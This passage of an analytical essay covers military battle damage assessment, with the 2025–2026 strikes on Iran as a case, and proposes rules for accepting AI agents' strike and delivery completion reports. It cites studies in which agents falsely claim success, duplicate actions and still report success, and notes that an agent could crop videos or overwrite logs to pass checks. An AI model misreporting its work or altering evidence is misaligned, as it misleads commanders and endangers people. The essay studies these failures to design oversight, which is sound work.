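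Phase 3 covers the whole target system, a group of targets that work together, such as an air defence network's headquarters, radars, missile batteries and their power supply. National agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) normally produce this assessment because it combines findings about many targets, including some that other commands attacked. Senior commanders and political leaders use it to judge whether a campaign is working.

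Later evidence can change the findings of any phase. The power station might produce a record like this one:

| Phase | First finding | Later evidence | Revised finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two transformers destroyed | A daylight image shows that one is only scorched | One destroyed, one lightly damaged |
| 2 | Severe loss of function, recovery in 5 to 10 days | Crews connect a spare transformer on the first afternoon | Recovery within a day |
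| 3 | Air defence network badly weakened | Radars transmit from every known site the next night | Network barely affected |

Here every revision makes the strike look less successful, but a revision can also make it look more successful, for example if a transformer that looked intact turns out to have a cracked core. Staff should put a date and time on every finding and keep the old versions. Otherwise someone may quote the first phase 1 report a week later as if it were current.

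Later assessments can differ greatly from early ones. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and footage from their aircraft seemed to prove it. According to Just Security's essay *What Counts as a Win?*, a NATO team on the ground months later confirmed 93 tanks hit and only 26 completely destroyed. The team may have undercounted, since the Serbian army had months to remove wrecks. But Serbian forces had also used decoys and moved equipment at night, and removed wrecks probably don't explain most of the gap.

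An AI agent's report that a strike is complete can contribute at most to phase 1. A headquarters could require the agent to state which phase its claim belongs to and what evidence supports it, which would make readers less likely to mistake "target hit" for "air defences weakened".

### What the confidence labels mean

Analysts label a finding "confirmed" when they are at least 95% sure of it, "probable" at 50 to 94%, and "possible" below 50%. Even when analysts judge their certainty well, up to one in twenty confirmed findings will be wrong. "Possible" is weaker than it sounds, because the analyst thinks the finding is more likely false than true.

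A label applies only to the finding it was written for, and even an accurate "confirmed" can mislead a reader who applies it to a wider effect. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that the bombs wrecked the station's switchyard, so they call the physical damage confirmed. If such damage stops the supply of electricity four times out of five, they can be only 76% sure that the station has lost its function, which makes that loss probable. If losing the station would cripple the air defence network in six cases out of ten, they can be only 46% sure that the network is crippled, which makes that effect possible. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the chance that the network fails for some other reason.

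Intelligence agencies also rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, a scale that is easily confused with the doctrine's labels. According to Just Security, these levels indicate the strength of the evidence behind the judgement. An analyst might think it 80% likely that a bunker survived but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on one early image. "Low confidence" means that the estimate could easily change when more evidence arrives, not that it is probably false.

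### Achieved, not achieved and unknown

Doctrine requires a separate judgement about whether the strike did what the commander wanted, because the damage level doesn't establish this. The task is "achieved" if the evidence shows that the strike met the commander's requirement, "not achieved" if it shows that the strike fell short, and "unknown" if the evidence is inconclusive.

In doctrine's airfield example, analysts judge the functional damage to be severe and expect the airfield to recover in 1 to 24 hours, but they still count the task as not achieved. This makes sense when the commander needs the airfield closed for longer than the repairs will take. Suppose the commander wants no enemy aircraft to take off for 48 hours while ships pass the airfield. Bombs crater the runway at the start of that period and stop all flights. Even if repairs take the full 24 hours, aircraft could attack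 the ships throughout the second day.

The same damage can lead to a different verdict if the estimated recovery time changes. If analysts expected repairs to take three to five days, the task would be achieved, as long as the estimate held. If they expected repairs to take 24 to 72 hours, the result would be unknown, because the runway might reopen before the ships had passed.

Counting "unknown" results as successes can overstate what an operation achieved. Staff may do it because most strikes probably work and a gap makes a briefing look incomplete. Suppose a commander orders attacks on ten power stations, and analysts judge six tasks achieved, one not achieved and three unknown. If the staff count the unknowns as successes, they will report 90% success, but the evidence supports any figure from 60% to 90%. The true figure is probably below the middle of that range. Buried and well-defended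 targets are hard both to see and to destroy, so the unknown cases are likely to include a higher proportion of failures than the rest.

Counting unknowns as successes also rewards people for not looking. A unit whose drone misses its observation window would get a better result than one whose drone films a running generator. Another proposal is that an AI agent's software should start every task at "unknown" and change it only when evidence arrives that the agent did not write. Some agents in Advani's study instead wrote "success" whenever they stopped.

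Two cases in Just Security's essay show how this error happens without any software. In 2003, US commanders believed that a missile strike had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", but he was captured alive months later. A wrecked building is poor evidence of who was inside, so the right judgement was "unknown" until someone identified a body. In Syria, reviewers who relied on overhead images often took a lack of visible casualties as evidence that strikes had harmed few civilians. Local people later reported many deaths, and internal reviews confirmed some of these reports.

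An "unknown" result shouldn't count as a failure either, because a second attack uses up weapons and puts aircrew and civilians at risk. The useful response is to decide who will look next, and when. Sometimes nobody can look for a long time, as after the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

### The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

The inspectors had no baseline for one important site when the bombing began. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium used in reactors and bombs. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

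On 22 June, US forces struck nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. Within hours, President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. His claim covered a whole target system, the subject of phase 3, and US intelligence agencies had not yet released a formal assessment.

In the next few days, someone leaked a preliminary DIA assessment to the press. According to the leaked summary, as reported by Just Security, Iran's most heavily fortified sites remained structurally intact and Iran had moved its enriched uranium. The DIA had low confidence in this assessment and had not coordinated it with the other agencies. Treating it as final would therefore have been a mistake, but so was dismissing it, since officials produced no evidence against it.

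Other officials commented on 25 and 26 June. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, cited "a body of credible intelligence" that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that rebuilding the sites would take years. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told reporters they could choose from words that included "decimating" and "obliterating". Ratcliffe's wording was weaker than Trump's, and Gabbard was estimating recovery time, but news reports often grouped the statements together as support for the president. The officials referred to new information from reliable sources but didn't disclose how well they had corroborated it or how confident they were, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was better than the DIA's.

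That weekend, the *Washington Post* reported on intercepted Iranian communications in which the damage sounded "less devastating than expected". This evidence was separate from the images but ambiguous. The speakers may not have known the state of the underground halls, and the phrase's meaning depends on how much damage they had expected.

Inspectors could have resolved much of this, but Iran did not let them into the bombed sites. By November 2025, they had returned to many facilities that the June attacks had not affected, according to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 2025). These visits showed that inspections in Iran were still possible, but they provided almost no information about the damage.

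Attacks hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The IAEA's first information came from outside. On 2 March, Grossi said in his *Introductory Statement to the Special Session of the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 2026) that the agency had so far found no radiation above the usual background, while the conflict was limiting communications. Normal radiation levels are reassuring for people nearby, but they don't show whether the centrifuges that enrich uranium still work.

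Later that month, Grossi said that the 2025 strikes had "considerably rolled back" the programme but that "a lot still has survived" (The Washington Times, 2026). He thought that some facilities and equipment had "most probably" survived, but that only inspectors could establish their condition.

Little new evidence emerged in the following months. In June, the IAEA reported that it had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). On 22 June, Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would let inspectors return, which he called "a major milestone". This was effectively a completion report about diplomacy, but the next day Iran's foreign ministry said that it had no plans for inspections of the damaged facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not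 be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

Iran's atomic energy chief said in August that inspections would have to wait for an approved protocol for sites damaged in war, according to the state broadcaster's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (Press TV, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented access and accused Iran of "stonewalling". In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

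By late 2026, then, the evidence was strong for the first phase and very weak for the third:

| Question | State of knowledge in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| How badly did the 2025 strikes damage the three enrichment plants known to be operating? | The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three. |
| Could any of their equipment still enrich uranium? | Some probably survived, but no inspector has examined it. |
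| Where is the highly enriched uranium? | Unknown to the IAEA, which has lost track of it for about a year and a half. |
| What is the state of the newer plant at Isfahan? | The IAEA doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. |

The last verified figure for the highly enriched uranium is also old. The IAEA estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025 and can't establish its present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Some diplomats believe that the newer Isfahan plant is in a tunnel network that the 2025 campaign targeted, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location was still unknown.

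This record supports neither the strongest public claims nor the view that the strikes failed. The DIA's early finding that fortified sites were structurally intact may be compatible with severe damage, because the shock of an explosion can wreck the delicate machines in an underground hall while leaving its walls standing. The claim that Iran had moved its uranium remains unproven, since nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is.

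The task judgement depends on what the task was. If it was to put the three plants out of operation for a year, the strikes probably achieved it, because most experts thought they had set the programme back at least that long. If it was to end the programme, the strikes did not achieve it. By March 2026 the administration wanted a peace deal to remove Iran's enriched uranium, which it would probably not have needed if the programme were gone. If the task was to keep Iran from using that uranium, it is unknown whether the strikes achieved it.

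Waiting has also made it harder, and perhaps impossible, to tell how much damage the bombs of June 2025 did on their own. When inspectors finally enter the sites, they will find the combined damage from two wars, altered by whatever Iran has repaired or removed.

### Damage in the 2026 war

The 2026 war required much more damage assessment than the 2025 strikes. By 26 March, US Central Command had counted more than 9,000 targets struck, including at least 140 naval vessels. The United States had no troops in Iran to inspect them. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told The Washington Times that US forces relied on drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which can circle a building and film it from several angles. He said this footage can be good evidence if a side controls the air and accepts losing some drones. Analysts thought the United States controlled the air over large parts of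 Iran but that other areas were still "highly contested", so the quality of the assessments probably varied by region.

Cancian's example was that a Reaper can show whether a building is "mostly intact", which is a phase 1 finding. Brad Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned in the same article against confusing "target struck", "damaged" and "destroyed". A damaged target may be easy or hard to repair. Central Command's figure of 9,000 was a count of targets struck, the weakest of these three claims. Even if analysts had confirmed damage at every one of them with 95% certainty, about 450 of those findings would be wrong.

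For months, outsiders had limited means of checking the damage. The satellite company Planet Labs had restricted access to its images at the US administration's request. Around the beginning of July, it restored access to those taken from 9 March onward. *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (Israel National News, 2026) summarises a *BBC News* analysis of these images. The release contained about 250,000 images, which showed destruction at nearly 800 military sites. At one air force base near Isfahan, at least 60 facilities appeared heavily damaged. Around Bushehr, the images showed damage to shipyards, missile sites and the airport's runway.

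Jeremy Binnie, a Middle East specialist at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that the visible damage was consistent with official American and Israeli accounts of a broad campaign. This is useful support because the images came from a private company and the people interpreting them were outside both governments. But it doesn't verify the figure of 9,000, because one site can contain dozens of targets and the images can't show sunken boats or the contents of a tunnel.

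The disagreement was over what Iran could still do. In October, Western intelligence assessments suggested that Iran had kept important weapons factories and could replenish its missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*. In mid-November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a US estimate that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. Ynet, citing that report, adds that this was at least half of Iran's stock just before the war. Ynet also contrasts the estimate with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's statements about crushing the missile programme and quotes an Israeli source who warned that Tehran was rearming.

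Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* (2026) says the estimate appears to contradict the Trump administration's earlier claims about the damage. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* gives the same figures. The three outlets seem to be passing on a single newspaper report, so they should count as one source. It is still significant because US officials had little reason to exaggerate how many missiles had survived their own campaign, although some may have wanted to make a case for more strikes or interceptors.

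The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The missiles Iran has now are those it had before the war, minus those it fired and those the strikes destroyed, plus those it has built since. Suppose, using invented figures, that Iran started with 3,000 missiles, fired 800 and built 300. If it now has 1,500, the strikes destroyed 1,000. If it has 2,000, they destroyed 500, and if it has 2,500, they destroyed none. The published range is therefore too wide to show how well the attacks on missile stores worked, unless someone also knows how many missiles Iran fired and built.

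The estimate is much better evidence about the threat. A commander defending a base cares how many missiles could arrive, whether they survived the bombing or were built last month. For that purpose, a claim that the strikes had destroyed Iran's missile force was false by November, even if it described real damage in March. It is less clear how many are ready to fire. Officials said they had difficulty tracking exactly how many were in storage and how many were ready for immediate launch, and a missile in a blocked tunnel may be useless until someone digs it out.

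The factories pose the same problem as the runway in the doctrine's example, but over a longer period. A bombed assembly hall may be out of use for a year, or its workers may move the surviving machines to another building within weeks. Satellite images can show new roofs and delivery trucks, but not how many working missiles leave the building. Nine months after the war began, public sources gave no reliable recovery time for Iran's missile production.

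## Rules for accepting, holding or rejecting a strike report

At 02:45 the assessment officer may know that the bombs probably wrecked the power station and that the headquarters looks dark. The commander of the ground attack planned for 03:00 needs to know whether to rely on the blackout. An acceptance rule prepares for that decision by setting in advance what evidence a completion report needs, who may approve it, and what others may do once it is approved. US doctrine already has most parts of such a rule for strikes by human crews. Combining them into a rule for AI agents is a proposal, not current practice.

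### Who reports, who assesses and who decides

In the combat assessment method that the Joint Targeting School teaches, the unit that carried out the strike gives the first estimate, and intelligence staff then assess the damage. If the strike fell short, intelligence staff recommend whether to attack again, operations staff agree or object, and the commander decides.

Each person involved in a strike report knows something the others may not. The crew know when and where they released the bombs, but they naturally want the mission to have succeeded. Intelligence staff have the images and the target's history, but may not know that the squadron has two bombs left or that friendly troops have moved closer. Operations staff should know both, and the commander answers for the consequences.

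An AI agent that passes on a strike order and reports the result takes the place of the striking unit, so it may give the first estimate but should not close its own task. If it did, a single mistake, such as a misread target number, could pass from the order to the final record without anyone else looking at it.

An agent that reports a strike should be able to add evidence and withdraw its claim, but not edit existing evidence. A pilot can exaggerate in a debriefing but usually can't change a recording that headquarters already holds. An agent with write access to the files could crop a video or overwrite a log, by mistake or because that is the easiest way to pass a check. Giving each role to a different agent wouldn't make them independent if they all ran on the same model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

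*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, uses a similar separation. When the agent declares that it has finished, a second program checks the work. The checker gets the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons, so a confident closing statement can't influence it. It must find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made.

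The checker in *StateAct* also can't edit the work. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) justifies such a restriction on the grounds that a checker that starts repairing the work is no longer an independent source of confirmation. Similarly, an assessment officer who ordered a second bomb to make the result fit the test would then be judging their own strike.

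A check also does little good if the agent can ignore it. In *VReAct* (2026), the controlling software enforces the verdict, so the agent can't continue after a rejection. But a fixed test lets through any error it doesn't cover. A test that checked only whether the missile hit the coordinates in the order might have passed the strike on the school in Minab. So someone outside the agent's chain of work has to check that the coordinates belong to the intended target.

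### Six states of a strike report

Under the proposed rule, every report starts in the first state below, and only a named person can move it forward. The examples refer to the strike on the power station.

| State | Evidence needed to enter it | Who approves | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | The agent's message, with the mission number and time | Nobody; the software records it | Send sensors to look; draft plans that are easy to change |
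| Impact confirmed | A recording or eyewitness account of the impact, or a fresh crater that is absent from earlier images | Operations duty officer | Start the damage assessment; stop tracking the weapon |
| Physical result assessed | Images of the station from before and after the strike, from a source the agent can't edit | Intelligence analyst | Move the reserve aircraft, if the analyst's confidence is high enough for that action |
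| Function assessed | Evidence about the station's output and the power at the headquarters, with an estimate of how long the outage will last | Senior intelligence officer | Ask the commander to approve actions that depend on the blackout |
| Closed | A verdict of achieved, not achieved or unknown under the written test, with no open dispute | Commander or a named deputy | Reassign the sensors; use the verdict in later planning |
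| Disputed | Credible contrary evidence, a missing original file or an unexplained change to the record | Anyone may open a dispute; the senior intelligence officer resolves it | Look again; pause actions that haven't started |

Rejecting a report means closing it as "not achieved", and holding it means leaving it in its current state while someone looks for more evidence. If nobody can continue looking, the commander may close the report as "unknown", but nobody may then treat the strike as a success.

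A report can skip a state. A night camera may show that the headquarters is dark hours before anyone gets a clear image of the station. The officer can then record the function as assessed and the physical result as unknown. Waiting for the image would delay the ground attack, which doesn't depend on the station's physical condition.

It should be easier to move a report away from acceptance than towards it. The agent can't approve its own success, but it should be able to open a dispute about it, because in Advani's tests agents' reports of failure were much more reliable than their reports of success. False alarms would take some of the officer's time, and the officer could count them.

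The software should record who relied on a strike report and for what, so that the duty officer can warn them at once if the report is later disputed. For example, if a guard post's lamp comes on at 03:20, after the ground attack has started, changing the report's label to "disputed" doesn't help troops who are already on the road.

Software can do part of the checking at each step. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), a program accepts a claim of completion only if every required statement has a receipt, meaning a record of evidence that belongs to this task and matches the right object, property and date. For the power station, this rule would exclude a genuine image of the right building taken the previous night. The method's guarantee depends on the requirements stating what completion involves and on the evidence record being faithful, and a program can't establish either by checking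 receipts.

### How certain is certain enough

A mistaken report matters more for some decisions than for others. Let *L* be the cost of accepting a false report, *D* the cost of withholding acceptance from a true one, and *p* the probability that the report is true. Accepting the report then has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and withholding acceptance has an average cost of *p* × *D*. Accepting is better when

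(1 − *p*) × *L* < *p* × *D*

which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*)

The commander has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but doesn't have to put a value on a soldier's life, because only the relative severity of the two mistakes matters.

Accepting a false report could be disastrous for the ground attack, because a headquarters that still has power can direct fire at the advancing troops. If the commander considers this 20 times as bad as needlessly holding the troops back, the threshold for accepting the report is a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, that it is true.

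Suppose two more aircraft are circling in case the station needs a second strike, and operations staff want to send them to another target. Leaving because of a false report would mean organising a new strike later, while staying despite a true one would waste fuel and might let the other target escape. The commander might judge the first mistake four times as bad as the second, which gives a threshold of 4/5, or 80%.

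The table compares three thresholds with the officer's beliefs from the earlier calculation.

| Later action | *L* to *D* | Threshold | Agent's report alone (70%) | One source (91%) | Two independent sources (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft tomorrow's target list without the station | 1 to 1 | 50% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Release the two aircraft | 4 to 1 | 80% | Hold | Accept | Accept |
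| Start the ground attack | 20 to 1 | 95% | Hold | Hold | Accept |

With one source, the expected loss from accepting the report for the ground attack is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 units, compared with 0.91 from withholding acceptance. For the aircraft, the expected loss from accepting is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 units, and from withholding it is again 0.91. The same evidence is therefore enough to release the aircraft but not to start the attack. Treating a report as true for some named purposes but not for others is called provisional acceptance.

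A commander who always demands 95% confidence is acting as if a false acceptance were always 19 times as bad as a needless delay. That standard is too strict for a draft target list and probably too lax when thousands of lives depend on the answer.

The probability has to be that of the specific outcome the action depends on. In the earlier example of the wrecked switchyard, if the aircraft's task was to make sure the station had stopped working, a 76% belief that it had would be too low even to release the aircraft.

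The formula can also make a bad judgement look precise. *L* should include harm to civilians and to other units, which an officer who wants to move quickly may overlook. The commander should therefore set the ratio before the strike, with advice from people who don't gain from an early approval. The inputs are rough, so an officer whose estimate is 94% has no strong reason to act differently from one whose estimate is 96%. When the estimate is close to the threshold, it is usually better to look again if there is time.

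### Accepting a strike that nobody observed

US doctrine already allows staff to assess some strikes without observing the result. In an estimated damage assessment, analysts work out the likely damage from weapon data and the crew's mission report. This is useful when a commander has attacked 40 warehouses but has enough drones to inspect only five.

The commander has to authorise the exception in advance for named types of target and weapon. Analysts label the result "possible", even if the weapon has an excellent record. A commander may allow an estimated assessment for infrastructure, but not for weapons of mass destruction.

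The threshold formula helps explain that last restriction. If a warehouse survives, it may need another strike next week, but if a store of nerve gas survives and everyone believes it is gone, thousands of people may die. If wrongly accepting a report does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly declining to accept it, the threshold would be 99.9%, and no weapon is reliable enough to reach that without someone looking at the result.

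The exception that lets staff trust a bomb with a good record does not extend to agents with good records. Testers can drop many bombs of the same model on instrumented ranges, and the next bomb from the factory will behave much like the last. But an agent's error rate can change when its supplier updates the model or when a user changes the task or the instructions.

A model's accuracy in reporting its own progress can change during a task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked agents in customer-service tests to state what stage each task had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but at most 12% of the time in between. Once the researchers removed some formatting that their software couldn't read, GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, when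 it tended to report finished tasks as unfinished. A staff that switched between GPT-6 Astra and either of the other models would expect the wrong kind of error if it relied on its earlier measurements.

In a second test, which resembles a strike order more closely, the same researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was no nearer completion, but false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine model setups. The test changed two things at once, so it's unclear which caused the rise. But an agent that passes a strike order to a squadron also leaves the decisive step to someone else, and the tenfold rise is a strong reason not to assume that an error rate measured in other settings will apply.

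An estimated assessment should therefore not be based on an agent's record, at least for now. The agent can still supply data for one by attaching the aircraft's own release record. Analysts can then make their estimate from the weapon's test data, and the agent's claim that the strike succeeded adds nothing to it.

A staff that wanted to extend the exception could try to collect comparable data through the random checks proposed earlier, keeping the model, instructions and type of task fixed. If 59 claims in a row were true, the staff could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such claims are true, because an agent with a lower rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. If one claim were false, the staff would need a larger sample. Even a perfect run would be weak evidence of how the agent performs once an enemy starts to deceive it.

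### Experiments on checking the result first

The proposed rule relies on someone checking the world before accepting a claim. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review the evidence on agents up to August 2026 and argue that a check should compare the observed state with the objective instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. They also conclude that the evidence that agents are increasingly able to act is more convincing than the evidence that anyone can verify what they did. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much such a check helps on office tasks in simulated systems.

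Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gave three models tasks in which the software could report success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. In each of 144 matched pairs of runs, the task, model and fault were the same, but only one agent could check the actual state before making its final claim. The check reduced the rate of wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points on average.

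The average covers large differences between models. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol could use the check, but it already reported cautiously enough to avoid the false claims the test was designed to provoke. The check helped more when the software had done only part of a job but reported all of it as done. In those cases it improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points, although this result comes from only 27 pairs.

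The zero isn't a good reason to drop the check for a cautious model, because a staff may not know whether its model is cautious on the staff's own tasks, and the next version may be less so. But the zero does mean nobody should promise a headquarters a 28-point improvement. Wang planted the faults, so the figures show how much the check helps when the software's reply is wrong, not how often that happens.

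The second experiment tested checking an action's result before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports 300 trials with a small Google model on two tasks, an invoice task and one that required activating a customer's account and sending exactly one welcome message. The simulated system sometimes completed an action without confirming it. When the software checked the result before any retry, the share of runs with a duplicated action at the highest fault level fell from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task.

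The share of tasks completed improved less clearly. It rose from 64% to 100% in the customer task at the highest fault level, but the other five differences were small enough to be due to chance. The test also favours the check, because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without looking, when a careful agent might have looked anyway.

The most relevant result for strikes comes from a separate experiment with three versions of the agent. The version that retried without checking completed about 58% of its tasks and duplicated an action in about 42% of runs. The version that checked and then retried if necessary completed 72% and duplicated an action in 28%. The version that checked but never retried did about as well, with 80% completed and 20% duplicated. In this experiment, checking produced the improvement, and allowing retries added no measurable benefit.

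A headquarters could find out which of its checks are worth having by removing them one at a time in an exercise. *TraceGrant* (2026) uses this design for office agents. One version of the system marks a step as done as soon as the agent sends the command, without checking whether the command worked. Another checks every step but lets the agent claim that the whole task is finished while some steps are still open. The test measures how many false completions each version accepts. With strike reports, staff could plant missed targets or forged images and count how many the remaining checks fail to catch.

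### Why a missing confirmation must not trigger a second strike

When an office agent fails a check, it is often safe to have it try again. *StateAct* does this up to three times. A strike agent that worked the same way could bomb the same place three more times because a drone camera was pointing at the wrong window.

Suppose the agent checks the headquarters at 01:10, ten minutes after the planned strike, and finds the lights on. The squadron may have cancelled the mission, the aircraft may be late, or the bombs may have hit the power station and a backup generator may be running. The agent can't tell which from the lights alone. A new strike order makes sense only if the mission was cancelled. If the aircraft are late, the order sends more bombs to a place they are about to hit, and if a generator is running, it attacks a power station that is already in ruins.

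*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule for when a software agent may retry an action. The agent may retry only if the first attempt has certainly ended without any effect and can't have one later, or if the receiving system guarantees that a repeated request won't have a second effect. Failing to see a result meets neither condition. The rule also counts an unjustified retry as an error even if it turns out well, which is the right standard for a second strike too.

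Even the strongest models can repeat an action when its effect isn't visible yet. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials with nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email. When a check could reveal that the first request had worked, the strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of trials. When the first request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, producing a duplicate in 56% of trials. Across the whole experiment, agents reported success in 90% of trials where they had duplicated an action.

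Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this. To guarantee that the task is completed within an hour when the first request is lost, a policy must resend the request within that hour. If the first request is instead delayed by two hours, the agent sees the same things during the first hour, so it resends the request and both take effect. Checking can prevent this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay and waits until it has passed before checking.

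Strikes often have such a time limit. An aircraft can stay in the air only as long as its fuel lasts, and the squadron can confirm that it landed with its bombs still on board. This is much stronger evidence that no attack took place than a lit window. The limit is longer for drones that circle for hours before attacking and for bombs with delayed fuzes, so the staff should write it into the order for each weapon.

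The rule by Liu and colleagues offers another solution, a unique number sent with the request so that the receiving system ignores repeats. When Li made all the simulated services accept such numbers, the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A mission number could do the same for a strike order, though it could not undo a second strike that had already happened. If the squadron's software recognises the number, the agent can safely resend an order that may have been lost, but if the agent resends it with a new number, the squadron may fly a second mission.

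The software that releases orders should enforce this, because an agent may not follow the rule reliably. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had to choose between the valid number and a useless extra one. It reused the valid number in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the extra one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. The experiment covered only four software tasks, but the wording of a label shouldn't affect whether a squadron receives a second order.

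The threshold formula also applies to a second strike. Let *N* be the harm from a needless second strike and *M* the harm from failing to make a necessary one. A second strike is worthwhile only when the probability that the first one failed is above *N* / (*N* + *M*). If *N* is twice *M*, that probability has to be above two thirds, so the officer's belief that the first strike succeeded has to be below one third.

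In the example, the officer would accept the report for the ground attack above 95% and recommend another strike below 33%. Between those thresholds, the officer should hold the report and look again. The agent's unconfirmed claim, at 70%, falls in this range. So does the case where one source reports a blackout and another reports lights, which left the officer at 57%. An automatic rule that orders a new strike whenever confirmation is missing would treat both cases as failures.

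A high probability that the first strike failed is not enough to justify a second, because the officer also has to explain why it failed. In the transformer example, a second strike may work if the first one missed, but not if a generator is keeping the lights on. If the building was never the right target, a second strike repeats the worst mistake of the first. Intelligence staff should therefore recheck the target before they recommend another attack. Operations staff then check whether repair crews, rescuers or friendly troops have arrived since the first strike, and the commander decides whether to attack again.

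Some targets leave little time to confirm a strike. If a mobile missile launcher is preparing to fire, taking a few minutes for a second look could give it time to destroy a city block. The commander can deal with this before the mission by ordering two weapons at the launcher from the start, after weighing the extra danger to people nearby, so that a person has already approved the second weapon. For other targets, an agent that lacks confirmation may ask the squadron whether the aircraft released their bombs, request another drone pass and ask operations staff to keep an aircraft available, but it may not issue a new strike order.

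## Confirming deliveries and deconfliction measures

A headquarters that can't tell whether a strike worked should not repeat it automatically, but it can often repeat a delivery at little risk. If a clinic gets twice as much insulin as it ordered, some medicine and a flight are wasted. A delivery is also easier to confirm than a strike, because someone at the other end usually wants it and can count what arrives. Deconfliction measures are harder to confirm than either, because they affect only what other crews do later. When a liaison officer passes on a convoy's route, for example, nothing visible changes on the ground.

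### From dispatch to usable supplies

As with a strike, "complete" can refer to different steps of a delivery: dispatch, arrival, receipt by the right people, or usable contents.

On 24 February 2016, the UN's World Food Programme made its first airdrop to Deir ez-Zor, a besieged city in eastern Syria. That day Stephen O'Brien, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the Security Council that, according to initial reports from Red Crescent teams on the ground, pallets had landed in the target area. But the next day the programme reported that, of the 21 pallets, four were damaged, seven had landed in no man's land, and ten were unaccounted for.

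The first report was reasonably independent because it came from people near the scene who had no part in the flight. But it was early, and seeing parachutes come down doesn't establish how many sacks arrived in usable condition. O'Brien was right to call the reports initial. A staff that closed the task based on them would have recorded a success when nobody had confirmed that even one pallet was usable.

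Supplies can also reach the wrong people. In October 2014, US aircraft dropped weapons and medical supplies to Kurdish fighters in the Syrian town of Kobani. The Pentagon said at first that one bundle had gone astray and that US aircraft had destroyed it. It corrected that count only after the Islamic State group published a video of its fighters with a captured bundle. The Pentagon then checked again and said that a second bundle had probably fallen into enemy hands.

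### A drone delivery with three outside checks

Suppose fighting has closed the road to a clinic. An AI agent plans a cargo drone flight to drop three crates by parachute into the clinic's yard. Each crate holds 40 packs of insulin, a location beacon and a temperature recorder. Before the flight, a supply officer defines success as having at least 100 usable packs in the clinic's refrigerator by noon. At 09:40 the drone's log records three releases, and the agent reports that the delivery is complete.

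| Time | Evidence | What the officer learns | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Drone's release log | Three crates left the drone | Where they landed |
| 09:44 | Location beacons | Two are in the yard and one is 600 metres away | Whether the beacons are still on the crates |
| 09:46 | Video from another unit's drone | People carry two crates into the clinic, and two men load the third onto a cart | Who the two men are |
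| 10:20 | Nurse's count, over the clinic's own radio | 78 packs are intact and 2 are broken | Whether the insulin froze or overheated |
| 10:35 | Temperature recorders, which the nurse reads | The 78 packs stayed cold enough without freezing | What happened to the third crate |

The clinic has 78 usable packs out of 120, or 65%, so the agent's report was a false success.

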